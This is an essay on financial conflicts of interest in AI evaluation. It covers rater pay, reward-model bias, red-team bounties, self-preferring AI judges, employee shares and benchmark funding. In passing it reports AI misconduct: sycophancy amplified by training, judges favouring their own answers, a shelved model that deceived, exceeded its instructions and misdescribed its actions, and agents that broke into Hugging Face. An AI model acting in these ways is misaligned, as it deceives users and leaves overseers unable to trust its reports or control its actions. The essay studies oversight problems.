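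Sponsors also decide what to measure. If a drug is known to cause little weight gain, its manufacturer can run a trial comparing its effect on weight with that of a drug known to cause a lot. A developer whose model rarely invents facts but often refuses harmless requests could commission a test of factual accuracy. Two of the antipsychotic trials counted a drug as equivalent to its competitor if it achieved just over 60 per cent of the competitor's effect. A claim that a new model is "no more dangerous" than the last could rest on a similarly generous margin.

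Researchers make more choices once the data are in. When patients drop out of a trial, researchers can either analyse only the readings they have or carry each patient's last reading forward to the end. Heres and colleagues warn that authors may report whichever looks better. Similarly, when a model crashes or runs out of time, AI testers can count the attempt as a failure or leave it out. Some trial reports described the sponsor's successes in detail and gave the bad news one sentence at the end. Companies also presented the same trial at several conferences under different lead authors, so that it looked like independent confirmation. A single AI evaluation could give the same impression if the developer and its business partners announced it separately.

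Finally, the sponsor can leave failures unpublished, which inflates results in much the same way as publishing only the best of several AI evaluations. Suppose a drug is as good as its competitor, and the difference measured in trials varies around zero with standard deviation *s*. If the company publishes only the trials in which its drug comes out ahead, the average published advantage will be about 0.8*s*.

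Heres and colleagues admit that they can't prove any of these choices changed a result, and they describe most of the problems as subtle. They also point out that company trials were often better run than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. One of their suggestions is to ask the competitor to recommend the dose for its own drug. AI developers could easily do something similar by asking competitors to choose the settings for their own models.

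### Do companies simply sponsor better products?

Drug companies have an innocent explanation for their good results. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, so they pay for trials of drugs that they already have reason to think will work. This can't explain the contradictory trials that Heres and colleagues found, because two drugs can't each be better than the other. But it might explain much of the gap in the Cochrane review, which compared trials of many products. AI developers could similarly say that they invite outside evaluators to test models they are confident about.

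In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) compared trials of the same drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials funded by others. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49 per cent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when it was compared with the same alternatives without that sponsorship. It was also the most effective drug in its trial about 67 per cent of the time with its manufacturer's sponsorship, compared with 39 per cent without it.

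Oostrom finds that companies do test more effective drugs, which explains part of the gap in results, although they also choose worse drugs to compare them with. But a large gap remains even when the drugs are the same. She estimates that removing the effect of sponsorship would cut a sponsored drug's lead over the others in its trial by about half. The rest may reflect real superiority, at least over the placebos and weaker drugs in some of these trials. The gap may be smaller in other areas of medicine, especially where the outcome is harder to dispute than a patient's mood.

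Most of the sponsorship effect arose because companies were more likely to publish a trial if their drug did well. The effect shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials, and it was smaller after 2005, when medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign that sponsors had gained an advantage through their choice of dose, trial length or patients, which casts doubt on some of Heres and colleagues' suspicions. However, her data covered only basic facts, such as patients' age and how ill they were, and would not show whether a competitor's drug had already failed to help them. Slanted trial designs may well contribute to the sponsorship effect, but there is much stronger evidence that selective publication does.

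AI developers have more opportunity to leave failures unpublished than drug companies do. A drug trial takes months and involves hospitals and patients who know it happened. A developer can rerun many tests hundreds of times in an afternoon without anyone outside the company knowing.

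## How do the incentives of paid raters and red-teamers affect AI feedback?

Drug companies seem to gain most from choosing which finished trials to publish. AI developers also pay for judgements much earlier, during training, and those judgements change the model itself. The raters who compare the model's answers usually own no shares in the developer and may not even know its name, but their pay depends on whether someone accepts their work and offers them more. Red-teamers are in a similar position, except that some are paid only when they find a fault.

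### How a rater's bias gets into a model

A model produces too many answers during training for people to score them all, so the developer uses raters' comparisons of answers to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model scores every answer, and training adjusts the original model to produce answers that score higher.

The usual formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

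chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

Here *r* is an answer's score and exp(*x*) is *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by one point wins 73 per cent of the time.

Suppose raters respond to an answer's true quality, *q*, but also to some feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as flattery or the developer's house style. Let *f* be 1 if the answer has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and let *b* be the weight raters give it. The scores that best predict their choices are then:

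*r* = *q* + *b* × *f*

The reward model learns the bias along with the quality. It cannot separate them because, as *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, preference labels indicate which answer won but not why.

Even a minority of biased raters can make a visible difference. Imagine two equally good models, one of them the developer's own "house" model. Seventy per cent of raters are neutral, and 30 per cent choose the house model 80 per cent of the time, perhaps because they learned to like its style on earlier jobs. The house model wins 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 80 = 59 per cent of comparisons. Ranking sites often express such results in Elo points, a scale borrowed from chess:

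lead = 400 × log₁₀(share won ÷ share lost)

This gives the house model a lead of about 63 points, the same lead it would have if it really were better and neutral raters preferred it 59 per cent of the time. Collecting more votes would make the ranking more precise but wouldn't correct it. With 10,000 comparisons, the margin of error is already only about one percentage point.

If a reward model learns from the same raters, training can make the bias much larger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised form of training that multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(*β* × *r*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number *β* measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. If answers with and without the house style are otherwise equally good, it follows that:

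odds of the house style after training = odds before × exp(*β* × *b*)

In the example, *b* is the natural logarithm of 0.59 ÷ 0.41, or about 0.36. If half of the model's answers had the house style before training, 59 per cent have it after training with *β* = 1, 86 per cent with *β* = 5 and 97 per cent with *β* = 10, although only 30 per cent of raters had the bias.

Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers used a reward model to select the best of several replies, having more replies to choose from increased sycophancy on those questions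 but reduced it on the others. Optimising a reward can therefore reduce a fault as well as amplify it, depending on whether replies with the fault score lower or higher. When the original model is already confident of the right answer, there is little sycophancy to amplify because the model rarely produces the wrong one.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a similar finding that training dramatically amplified a slight tendency for longer answers to win. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same reasoning to biases that come from a rater's state. None of this research involved a financial stake, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the source of the bias.

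### What a rater's pay depends on

Pay varies widely. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, reports a median wage of $15 an hour among 160 American data workers surveyed in 2025. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour to civil rights lawyers. Even for similar work, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* put the typical advertised rate in law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on one platform and $24 on another in early December 2026. A high wage gives the rater more to lose by annoying the client, even though it isn't a reward for a favourable verdict.

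Silva writes in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* that many crowdwork platforms pay raters for a task only if the client approves the work. This is uncomfortably close to a contingent fee. Clients presumably reject work because it is careless, not because it criticizes their model, but a rater who gets no good explanation for a rejection can't be sure which was the reason.

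The work is also insecure. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, follows a writer called Katya who took a job through Mercor, a company that supplies training data. Managers never told her whose AI she was training, referring only to "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor later announced that it was cancelled. When another offer came a few days later, she accepted it and worked until she had to sleep. A rater in her position can't favour a developer whose name she doesn't know, but she has good reason to give whoever checks her work what they seem to want.

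The companies that hire raters are under similar pressure. Silva found that a single client can provide between 14 and 48 per cent of a supplier's revenue. One supplier, Appen, got about 30 per cent of its income from Google when Google ended their contract in 2024. Financial auditors treat getting 10 or 15 per cent of revenue from one client as a warning sign.

Pay can also reward speed. More than half of the surveyed workers who had a target time for each task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey recruited people through social media and worker networks, so it may have attracted the unhappiest workers, but the complaint is plausible. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review that draws on older studies, also warns that flat pay per item encourages speed over accuracy.

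Careless rating, if it is random, shrinks the better model's lead but does not reverse it, as biased rating can. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, report that more than 20 per cent of the labels in many preference datasets are unreliable. They model a rater as someone who either considers a comparison properly or flips a coin. If 30 per cent of choices are coin flips, a model that careful raters would prefer 60 per cent of the time wins only 57 per cent, and its lead falls from 70 Elo points to 49. But a rater in a hurry may instead pick whichever answer looks longer or more confident, and the reward model will learn that bias.

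### Paying raters to agree

A developer can encourage care by mixing in "golden questions", to which it already knows the answer, and paying a bonus to raters who get them right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of golden question on 90 paid raters: disguised ones that looked like any other comparison, and obvious ones that contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". Raters who got all the disguised questions right were more accurate on the rest of the task than those who missed one, and the gap was wider than with the obvious questions.

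The weakness of this method is that somebody has to supply the right answers. Liu and colleagues used an existing reward model to find the comparisons it was most certain about, and suggest that human experts then check the selection. On most of the datasets they examined, the most confident tenth of the model's predictions matched human choices more than 90 per cent of the time. But if a developer used its own reward model, and that model already gave higher scores to the house style, the bonus would teach new raters to prefer that style too, without anyone asking them to favour the company. Their choices would then go into the next reward model.

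*How Humans Help LLMs* proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves, which requires no reference answers. This catches people who click at random, but a rater who always prefers the paying company's model is consistent and would pass.

The same paper compares two ways of paying raters for quality, meaning whatever the developer's checks measure. With a pass-or-fail bonus, a rater has little reason to do better than the pass mark. The developer loses out because it can't observe effort directly, but this loss shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √(*n* log *n*), where *n* is the number of answers it checks. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ *n*. Going from 100 checks to 1,000 would cut the loss to about a quarter under the first scheme and a tenth under the second.

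None of these studies varied who paid the raters or which answer the payer wanted to win, so none isolates the effect of a financial stake. *JudgmentBench* (2026) comes close to offering a comparison, because lawyers from some firms rated legal work for free while the data company Snorkel AI paid others, typically $100 to $150 an hour. But the two groups differed in other ways, and neither had an obvious reason to prefer a particular result. Pay for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of comparisons, depended on factors such as skill and local living costs, not on which answer the rater chose. The best evidence on stakes is still the experiment on forensic experts, who favoured the side they believed had hired them. Unlike those experts, many raters don't know which side hired them, so the effect on raters may well be smaller.

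### Suppliers that also rank their customers

Scale AI sells developers the work of its raters and also publishes rankings of their models, called the SEAL leaderboards. According to its website, the company funds and writes the leaderboard questions and keeps them private. This prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair.

In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, according to Fortune (2025). Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, but the company said that he would have no part in running the business and that directors would recuse themselves where conflicts arose. His successor, Jason Droege, said in Bloomberg Law's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) that Meta had no "preferential access".

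Some of Meta's competitors were not reassured. Google, which reportedly provided about a fifth of Scale's revenue, quickly cut ties. It reportedly worried that Meta would learn its plans. OpenAI was also winding down its work with Scale, though a spokesperson said this had begun before the deal. The deal's effect on Scale's rankings got less attention, but Scale has an obvious conflict of interest when it ranks its part-owner's models against those of its customers and former customers.

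It isn't clear whether the conflict would raise or lower a developer's score. Scale might want to please Meta, or the developers who still buy its data, but it can also profit from a bad score because it sells training data. *Scale AI*, an encyclopaedia article, describes a product called Scale Evaluation that finds a model's weaknesses and flags where more training data would help. A supplier that writes both the training material and the test could also help its customers without altering any scores, because the two resemble each other. None of this proves that Scale has slanted a ranking, but a reader can't rule it out without knowing what each developer bought.

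In September 2025, Scale added a ranking based on votes by its contributors in more than 100 countries. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) quotes a product manager who said that contributors liked the free access to expensive models, and that voting was voluntary and unpaid. But contributors who also do paid work for Scale may have spent months learning what a particular customer counts as a good answer, like the 30 per cent in the example above.

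Scale was still scoring models in November 2026, when *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* (Sehwag, 2026) announced results for 19 models on 1,860 scenarios in Singaporean law. Working with a government agency probably helps, but Scale still has commercial ties to developers. Other suppliers have such ties too, and Silva counts at least nine other data companies that have taken investment from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia.

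### Paying red-teamers

Red-teaming is one of the jobs that AWU-CWA and TechEquity list for data workers, so at least some of it probably happens under the same time limits as rating. A red-teamer on a flat fee earns the same whether or not she breaks the model, so the fee gives her no reason to falsify a result but little reason to keep trying after many attempts have failed. Her incentives also depend on what the developer wants at the time. Engineers who are still fixing a model may rehire the tester who breaks it most often, while a team that hopes to launch next week may not.

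A bounty gives a red-teamer a strong reason to keep trying as long as she thinks she can succeed. If she could earn $2,000 for a week of ordinary work, she would need at least a 20 per cent chance of winning a $10,000 bounty to justify spending a week on it. If better safeguards cut that chance to 5 per cent, the developer would have to offer $40,000 to keep her. If the bounty stayed at $10,000, she and other skilled people would leave, and the developer could truthfully announce that nobody had claimed it. An unclaimed bounty is good evidence of safety only if readers know how many capable people tried, and for how long.

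Developers and red-teamers have opposite incentives when judging how serious a fault is, so it matters who decides. If a critical fault pays $10,000 and a moderate one $1,000, the developer saves $9,000 by calling it moderate and also avoids a critical fault on its record. The red-teamer may exaggerate to earn more. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first "universal jailbreak" (a single method of getting past safeguards) that worked on all ten of its biology and chemistry questions for ChatGPT agent. A fixed test like this leaves less room for argument about whether someone has won, but the developer still chose the questions. A grader whom neither side can reward would be better placed to settle disputes, ideally using severity levels that the developer published before testing began.

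OpenAI's bounty also required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. This is reasonable when a working method could help someone make a weapon. But a red-teamer who can't discuss her finding also can't complain publicly if the developer downgrades it or leaves it unfixed. AWU-CWA and TechEquity say that restrictive agreements make data workers afraid to speak out about their conditions, and the same fear could easily extend to the faults they find. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish. After a similar delay, a red-teamer who found a dangerous AI fault could at least be free to disclose that she had found it, how serious the grader thought it was and whether the developer had fixed it, without revealing the method.

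### When the rater is an AI model

Developers and researchers increasingly use AI models to judge answers because models are faster and cheaper than people. A model has no financial stake of its own, but its developer does, and so does a company that picks its own model as the judge.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

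self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting how often a model puts itself first would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5, for example, ranked its own answers above 99.4 per cent of competing answers, but its self-preference was just under one place because the other judges also tended to put its answers first.

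Hiding the models' names did little to prevent self-preference. When the researchers revealed the names, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The judges were probably responding to familiar style or reasoning, which remain visible without the names. In simulated consultations with patients, the average effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

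Physicians had not finished their blinded review, so it isn't clear whose rankings were closest to expert opinion. A model may also favour its own answer because it correctly recognises a strength that the others miss. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests whether models respond safely on matters of child safety, found no strong sign that judges were more lenient with models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) stresses that researchers need to adjust for answer quality, since a judge that prefers its own family's answers may be preferring better ones.

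Using several judges from different developers reduces the problem. If every model in a ranking also served as a judge and all were equally biased, their biases would cancel out in the average. But GPT-5.6 Sol's self-preference was about nine times that of the smaller Qwen model, so a panel of these eight would still give GPT-5.6 Sol an advantage. Leaving out each judge's verdicts on its own developer's models would be safer.

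AI judges can also replace human raters in training, and their biases then enter the reward model in the same way. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted a reward model to choices made by Google's Gemma, which was following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it. The researchers could prevent this by ruling out positive weights for any behaviour on a list of undesirable ones. A developer could add favouritism towards its own products to such a list, but the method would miss any bias that nobody thought to list.

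## Can employees who hold shares judge their own company's models?

Developers' own employees run most of the tests used to decide whether a model is ready for release. Unlike many raters, they know whose model they are judging, and much of their pay comes as shares in the developer. American rules bar financial auditors from holding shares in the companies they audit.

### How the shares work

Developers typically grant new employees shares that "vest" over about four years, meaning that employees gradually gain full ownership of them for as long as they stay. Suppose a tester received $4 million of shares a year ago, so that $1 million has vested and $3 million hasn't. If she reports a serious fault and the resulting delay cuts the company's value by 2 per cent, she loses $80,000 on paper. If the company dismisses her, she loses the unvested $3 million. Even a rise of 3 percentage points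 in her chance of dismissal would cost her more on average ($90,000) than the fall in the share price. Staying on good terms with her managers may therefore matter more to her than the share price, which is the main concern of most people who worry about employee shares.

The sums are large. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, as Hale (2026) reported in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Employees of an unlisted company can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale, and the company decides who may take part. About 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, or $11 million each on average, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). Only people who had held their shares for two years could sell, and about 75 of them reached the $30 million limit.

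*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) reports that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together cashed out $14 billion by June 2026. In August, OpenAI bought back roughly $7 billion more in shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued the company at $852 billion (金融界, *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元*, 2026). In Anthropic's own sale, employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion in shares that investors had reportedly offered to buy. Some may have been waiting for a better price after the company lists.

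That listing is now close. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, says the company has applied to trade on Nasdaq. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. A listing makes shares much easier to sell, but companies usually stop staff from selling for up to six months afterwards. A tester who discovers a serious fault during those months can watch the share price but can't sell. Later, insider trading law would still forbid her to sell because of a bad result that the public doesn't know about.

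### The debate over Joe Carlsmith's move

In 2025, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on the risks of advanced AI, announced that he was leaving a grantmaking organisation to help shape the character of Anthropic's Claude models. In the online discussion, one commenter asked why he felt comfortable taking shares. The commenter thought that someone in such a job should, as a basic precaution, make sure he wouldn't lose a huge sum if he concluded that further training or release was unsafe.

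Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that it was worst for a company's leaders, who have the most shares and the most influence. He planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value. But he decided to accept the shares for now and reconsider later, partly because he could donate the money and partly because he wanted security for himself and his family.

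He also separated several policies that people tend to treat as one. A company could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash while keeping their total pay the same. Safety staff could also refuse their shares and earn much less than their colleagues. The objection that talented people would move to other teams is a strong one against this last policy, because many good researchers care about both safety and money, and a large pay cut would push some of them towards making models more capable instead.

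The objection is much weaker if the company pays employees the same value in cash instead of shares. Employees who expect the shares to rise sharply would still feel they were missing out, so a company might have to pay somewhat more than the shares are worth today. Anthropic could afford to do this. It has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

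Another Anthropic employee doubted that giving up shares would do much good. He had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money and couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he did. He thought his friends, his colleagues and his choice of city biased him far more. That social pressure is surely real, but people often underestimate their own bias, as the agents in Moore and colleagues' experiment did. A company can also change how it pays people by rewriting a contract, whereas social pressure is hard to remove.

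His argument about donations was better. He had made a binding pledge to give half his shares to charity, and he described a scheme in which Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that early employees give, on up to half their shares. Someone who cares about the charities still has a stake in the company after making such a pledge. Giving up his own shares wouldn't remove that stake either, because colleagues with far larger holdings support similar causes and he would still want those holdings to grow. A ban on shares would therefore do least to remove the conflict of interest for employees who are most motivated by doing good, though it would still work for those who want the money for themselves, for example to buy a house.

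Some participants saw an advantage in safety staff having shares. A tester who asks for a delay can tell her colleagues that it will cost her money too, and they may take her more seriously. But outsiders are more likely to trust someone with no shares, because they can't easily tell what is good for the share price and many already suspect that warnings about AI are a form of advertising.

### How much can one tester affect the share price?

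Employees sometimes reply that their shares don't matter because they have little influence. This is roughly right for a junior tester. If her report changes the chance of the 2 per cent fall by only 10 percentage points, the expected loss on her $4 million of shares is $8,000, which is small beside her salary. An executive who makes the final decision and holds $200 million of shares would lose $4 million from the same fall. The case for banning shares is therefore strongest for the few people who set the safety thresholds and approve releases. But these people rely on reports from junior testers who depend on them for promotion, so an executive's shares can influence the testers' work even if the testers hardly think about their own shares.

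### Do long-dated shares reward caution?

Employees who can't sell their shares for years have a reason to avoid anything that would ruin the company. Regulators applied this idea to banks after the 2008 financial crisis. European rules require large banks to pay at least half of senior staff's bonuses in shares or similar instruments and to hold back part of the bonus for years.

Suppose that releasing a poorly tested model would raise a developer's value by 5 per cent, but might cause a disaster that destroys 80 per cent of it. An employee who can sell her shares straight after the launch keeps the full gain. One who has to hold them until the danger has passed has a financial reason to oppose the launch only if the chance of disaster is above about 6 per cent. If it is 3 per cent, she still gains about 2.5 per cent on average.

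A 3 per cent chance of a disaster that large would horrify most of the public. Shares can't fall below zero, however many people outside the company get hurt, so even an employee who can never sell will accept more risk than the public would. Shares that an employee must hold for years are better than shares they can sell next month, but they only give the employee a reason to protect the company's value.

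The banks are also a discouraging precedent. Employees owned about a third of Bear Stearns when it collapsed in 2008, and many lost most of their savings. Harvard researchers later calculated that its top executives had taken out about $1.4 billion in bonuses and share sales over the preceding years. OpenAI's share sales similarly let employees take out a fortune before anyone knows how the company's riskier decisions will turn out. But someone who has already taken out $30 million can afford to be fired, so the sales may make some employees more outspoken.

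It isn't clear that an accident would lower a company's share price much. In August 2026, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI bought shares from its employees at the same valuation as in March. But OpenAI had been planning the deal since March, so the price may not have reflected what investors thought by August.

### What happened at OpenAI

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had told departing employees they would lose their vested shares unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. Under the agreement, they also could not mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth.

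Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI withdrew the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Soon after, it said that former employees could take part in share sales on the same terms as current ones. But the threat may have discouraged criticism even if OpenAI never carried it out, and nobody can measure how much criticism people withheld.

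The dispute of October 2026 is harder to judge. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details.

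Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter also warned that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

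Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, including safety researchers. But OpenAI's employees may not know much more than the public does. If they can't tell which conversation with METR led to Korbak's dismissal, their safest course is to tell outside evaluators less, and those with the most unvested shares have the most reason to do so. They would have this incentive even if OpenAI's account is accurate.

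The best evidence that employees with shares can still report problems with their own company's models comes from eleven days earlier. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its own researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that it could fail to describe its actions accurately.

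OpenAI was preparing to list at the time, so its employees had good reason to want a successful launch. The testers reported the faults anyway, and their managers acted. But an assistant that ignores its instructions and lies about it is also a bad product, and OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing one two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The delay was also short, because a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. A harder test would be a model that customers love but that gives dangerous help to a few people planning an attack. Employees would then have a financial interest in a release that endangered the public, and if testers stayed quiet, outsiders might never find out.

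### Partial remedies

Paying the most influential safety staff in cash would remove their direct stake in the share price, but not their fear of dismissal. It also wouldn't remove the conflict for people who keep their shares when they leave to join an outside evaluator.

Deferred pay could give testers a reason to care about mistakes that emerge later. A developer could hold back part of a tester's pay, in cash, and reduce it if a review found that she had hidden or ignored a problem. But this would give the developer the same power over her that OpenAI had over its staff in 2024. An outside trustee could hold the money instead, and the contract could say that she never loses it for criticising the company.

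A tester whose boss runs the launch has to bring bad news to the person who least wants it. She would have less to fear if a board committee set her pay and had to approve her dismissal, much as audit committees now protect financial auditors from managers. That committee would need to be independent too. In 2024, OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay releases. Anthropic's prospectus describes a trust of "financially disinterested" trustees who can generally elect most of the company's directors. However, Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees, who hold the most shares, can together overrule the trust.

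Whistleblower laws protect employees who report problems that their managers won't fix. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, bars large-scale developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

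The law covers only reports of breaches of the law itself and of dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A tester who thinks her company is exaggerating its model's reliability would usually need some other protection. Outside evaluators also aren't on the list of permitted recipients, so the law would not clearly protect an employee dismissed for what she told METR. Developers could close that gap by promising, in employment contracts and agreements with evaluators, not to punish staff for answering an evaluator's questions truthfully.

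## What happens when AI companies fund the benchmarks they are scored on?

Developers often advertise new models with scores on benchmarks that outsiders wrote. Hard questions are expensive to write, and developers are among the few organisations willing to pay for them. A developer that pays may get to see the questions in advance, control which scores become public or influence what the benchmark measures. The main dispute about access to questions concerns FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded, and the main one about selective reporting concerns the ranking site Chatbot Arena. No one has proved that a developer cheated in either case, but both show that outsiders can check very little.

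### FrontierMath

Epoch AI wanted a maths benchmark that would challenge even the best models, and approached several potential funders. OpenAI agreed to pay and commissioned 300 advanced problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems and signed agreements to keep them confidential. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, a post on the forum LessWrong said most of the mathematicians believed that only Epoch would use their work.

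Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to say publicly that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only when it was about to unveil its o3 model. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, when no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. The same day, Epoch updated its paper to thank OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark", but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the questions.

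The remaining details came out in January 2025, after an Epoch AI contractor complained on LessWrong that contributors hadn't been told about OpenAI's funding. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell them. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI owned all 300 problems and could see every question and solution, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was setting aside. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. Epoch also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying.

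Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train its models on the problems. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the industry, wasn't satisfied. He called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" in an interview (quoted in Meyer, 2025) and wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material even indirectly. The promise also left a large gap, because a developer that has the questions and answers can test many versions of a model on them and keep the one that scores best, without training on any of the problems. Its competitors can't do this if they have to ask Epoch to run the test.

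### Did access raise o3's score?

The 50 problems set aside, known as a holdout set, were meant to show whether a model had learned the solutions to the other problems, since such a model should do noticeably worse on the holdout. But Epoch was still preparing the set a month after OpenAI published its score. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said he believed the score was accurate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it yet.

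In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released to the public. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems. There are several innocent explanations for the gap between this score and 25 per cent.

One possible explanation for o3's lower score in Epoch's test is that OpenAI had changed the model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on its own reasoning puzzles, said that every version of o3 on sale was smaller than the one it had tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released o3 did much worse on those puzzles, as one would expect if the public model was weaker. An OpenAI employee said the company had adjusted the public model for speed and everyday use. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results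 had included a lower figure that matched Epoch's.

Differences in testing may also explain the 15-point gap. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used better supporting software or let the model work for longer on each problem. OpenAI's score may also have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI took advantage of its access, and much better evidence that a launch score can describe a system that customers can't buy.

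Later models allow a more direct check. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares problems whose solutions OpenAI could see with those whose solutions it couldn't. On the main set, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the 237 problems with visible solutions and 42 per cent of the 53 with hidden solutions. On Tier 4, a harder set added in 2025, it solved 25 per cent of the 28 problems with visible solutions and 55 per cent of the 20 with hidden ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

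This is reassuring, but the check isn't very sensitive. With only 53 hidden problems, a real advantage of 10 percentage points would fail to reach statistical significance about three times in four. The visible and hidden problems may also differ in difficulty. Epoch could correct for that by comparing OpenAI's models with a competitor's on both sets. If only OpenAI's did better on the visible problems, access would be the likely reason.

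### FrontierMath since the dispute

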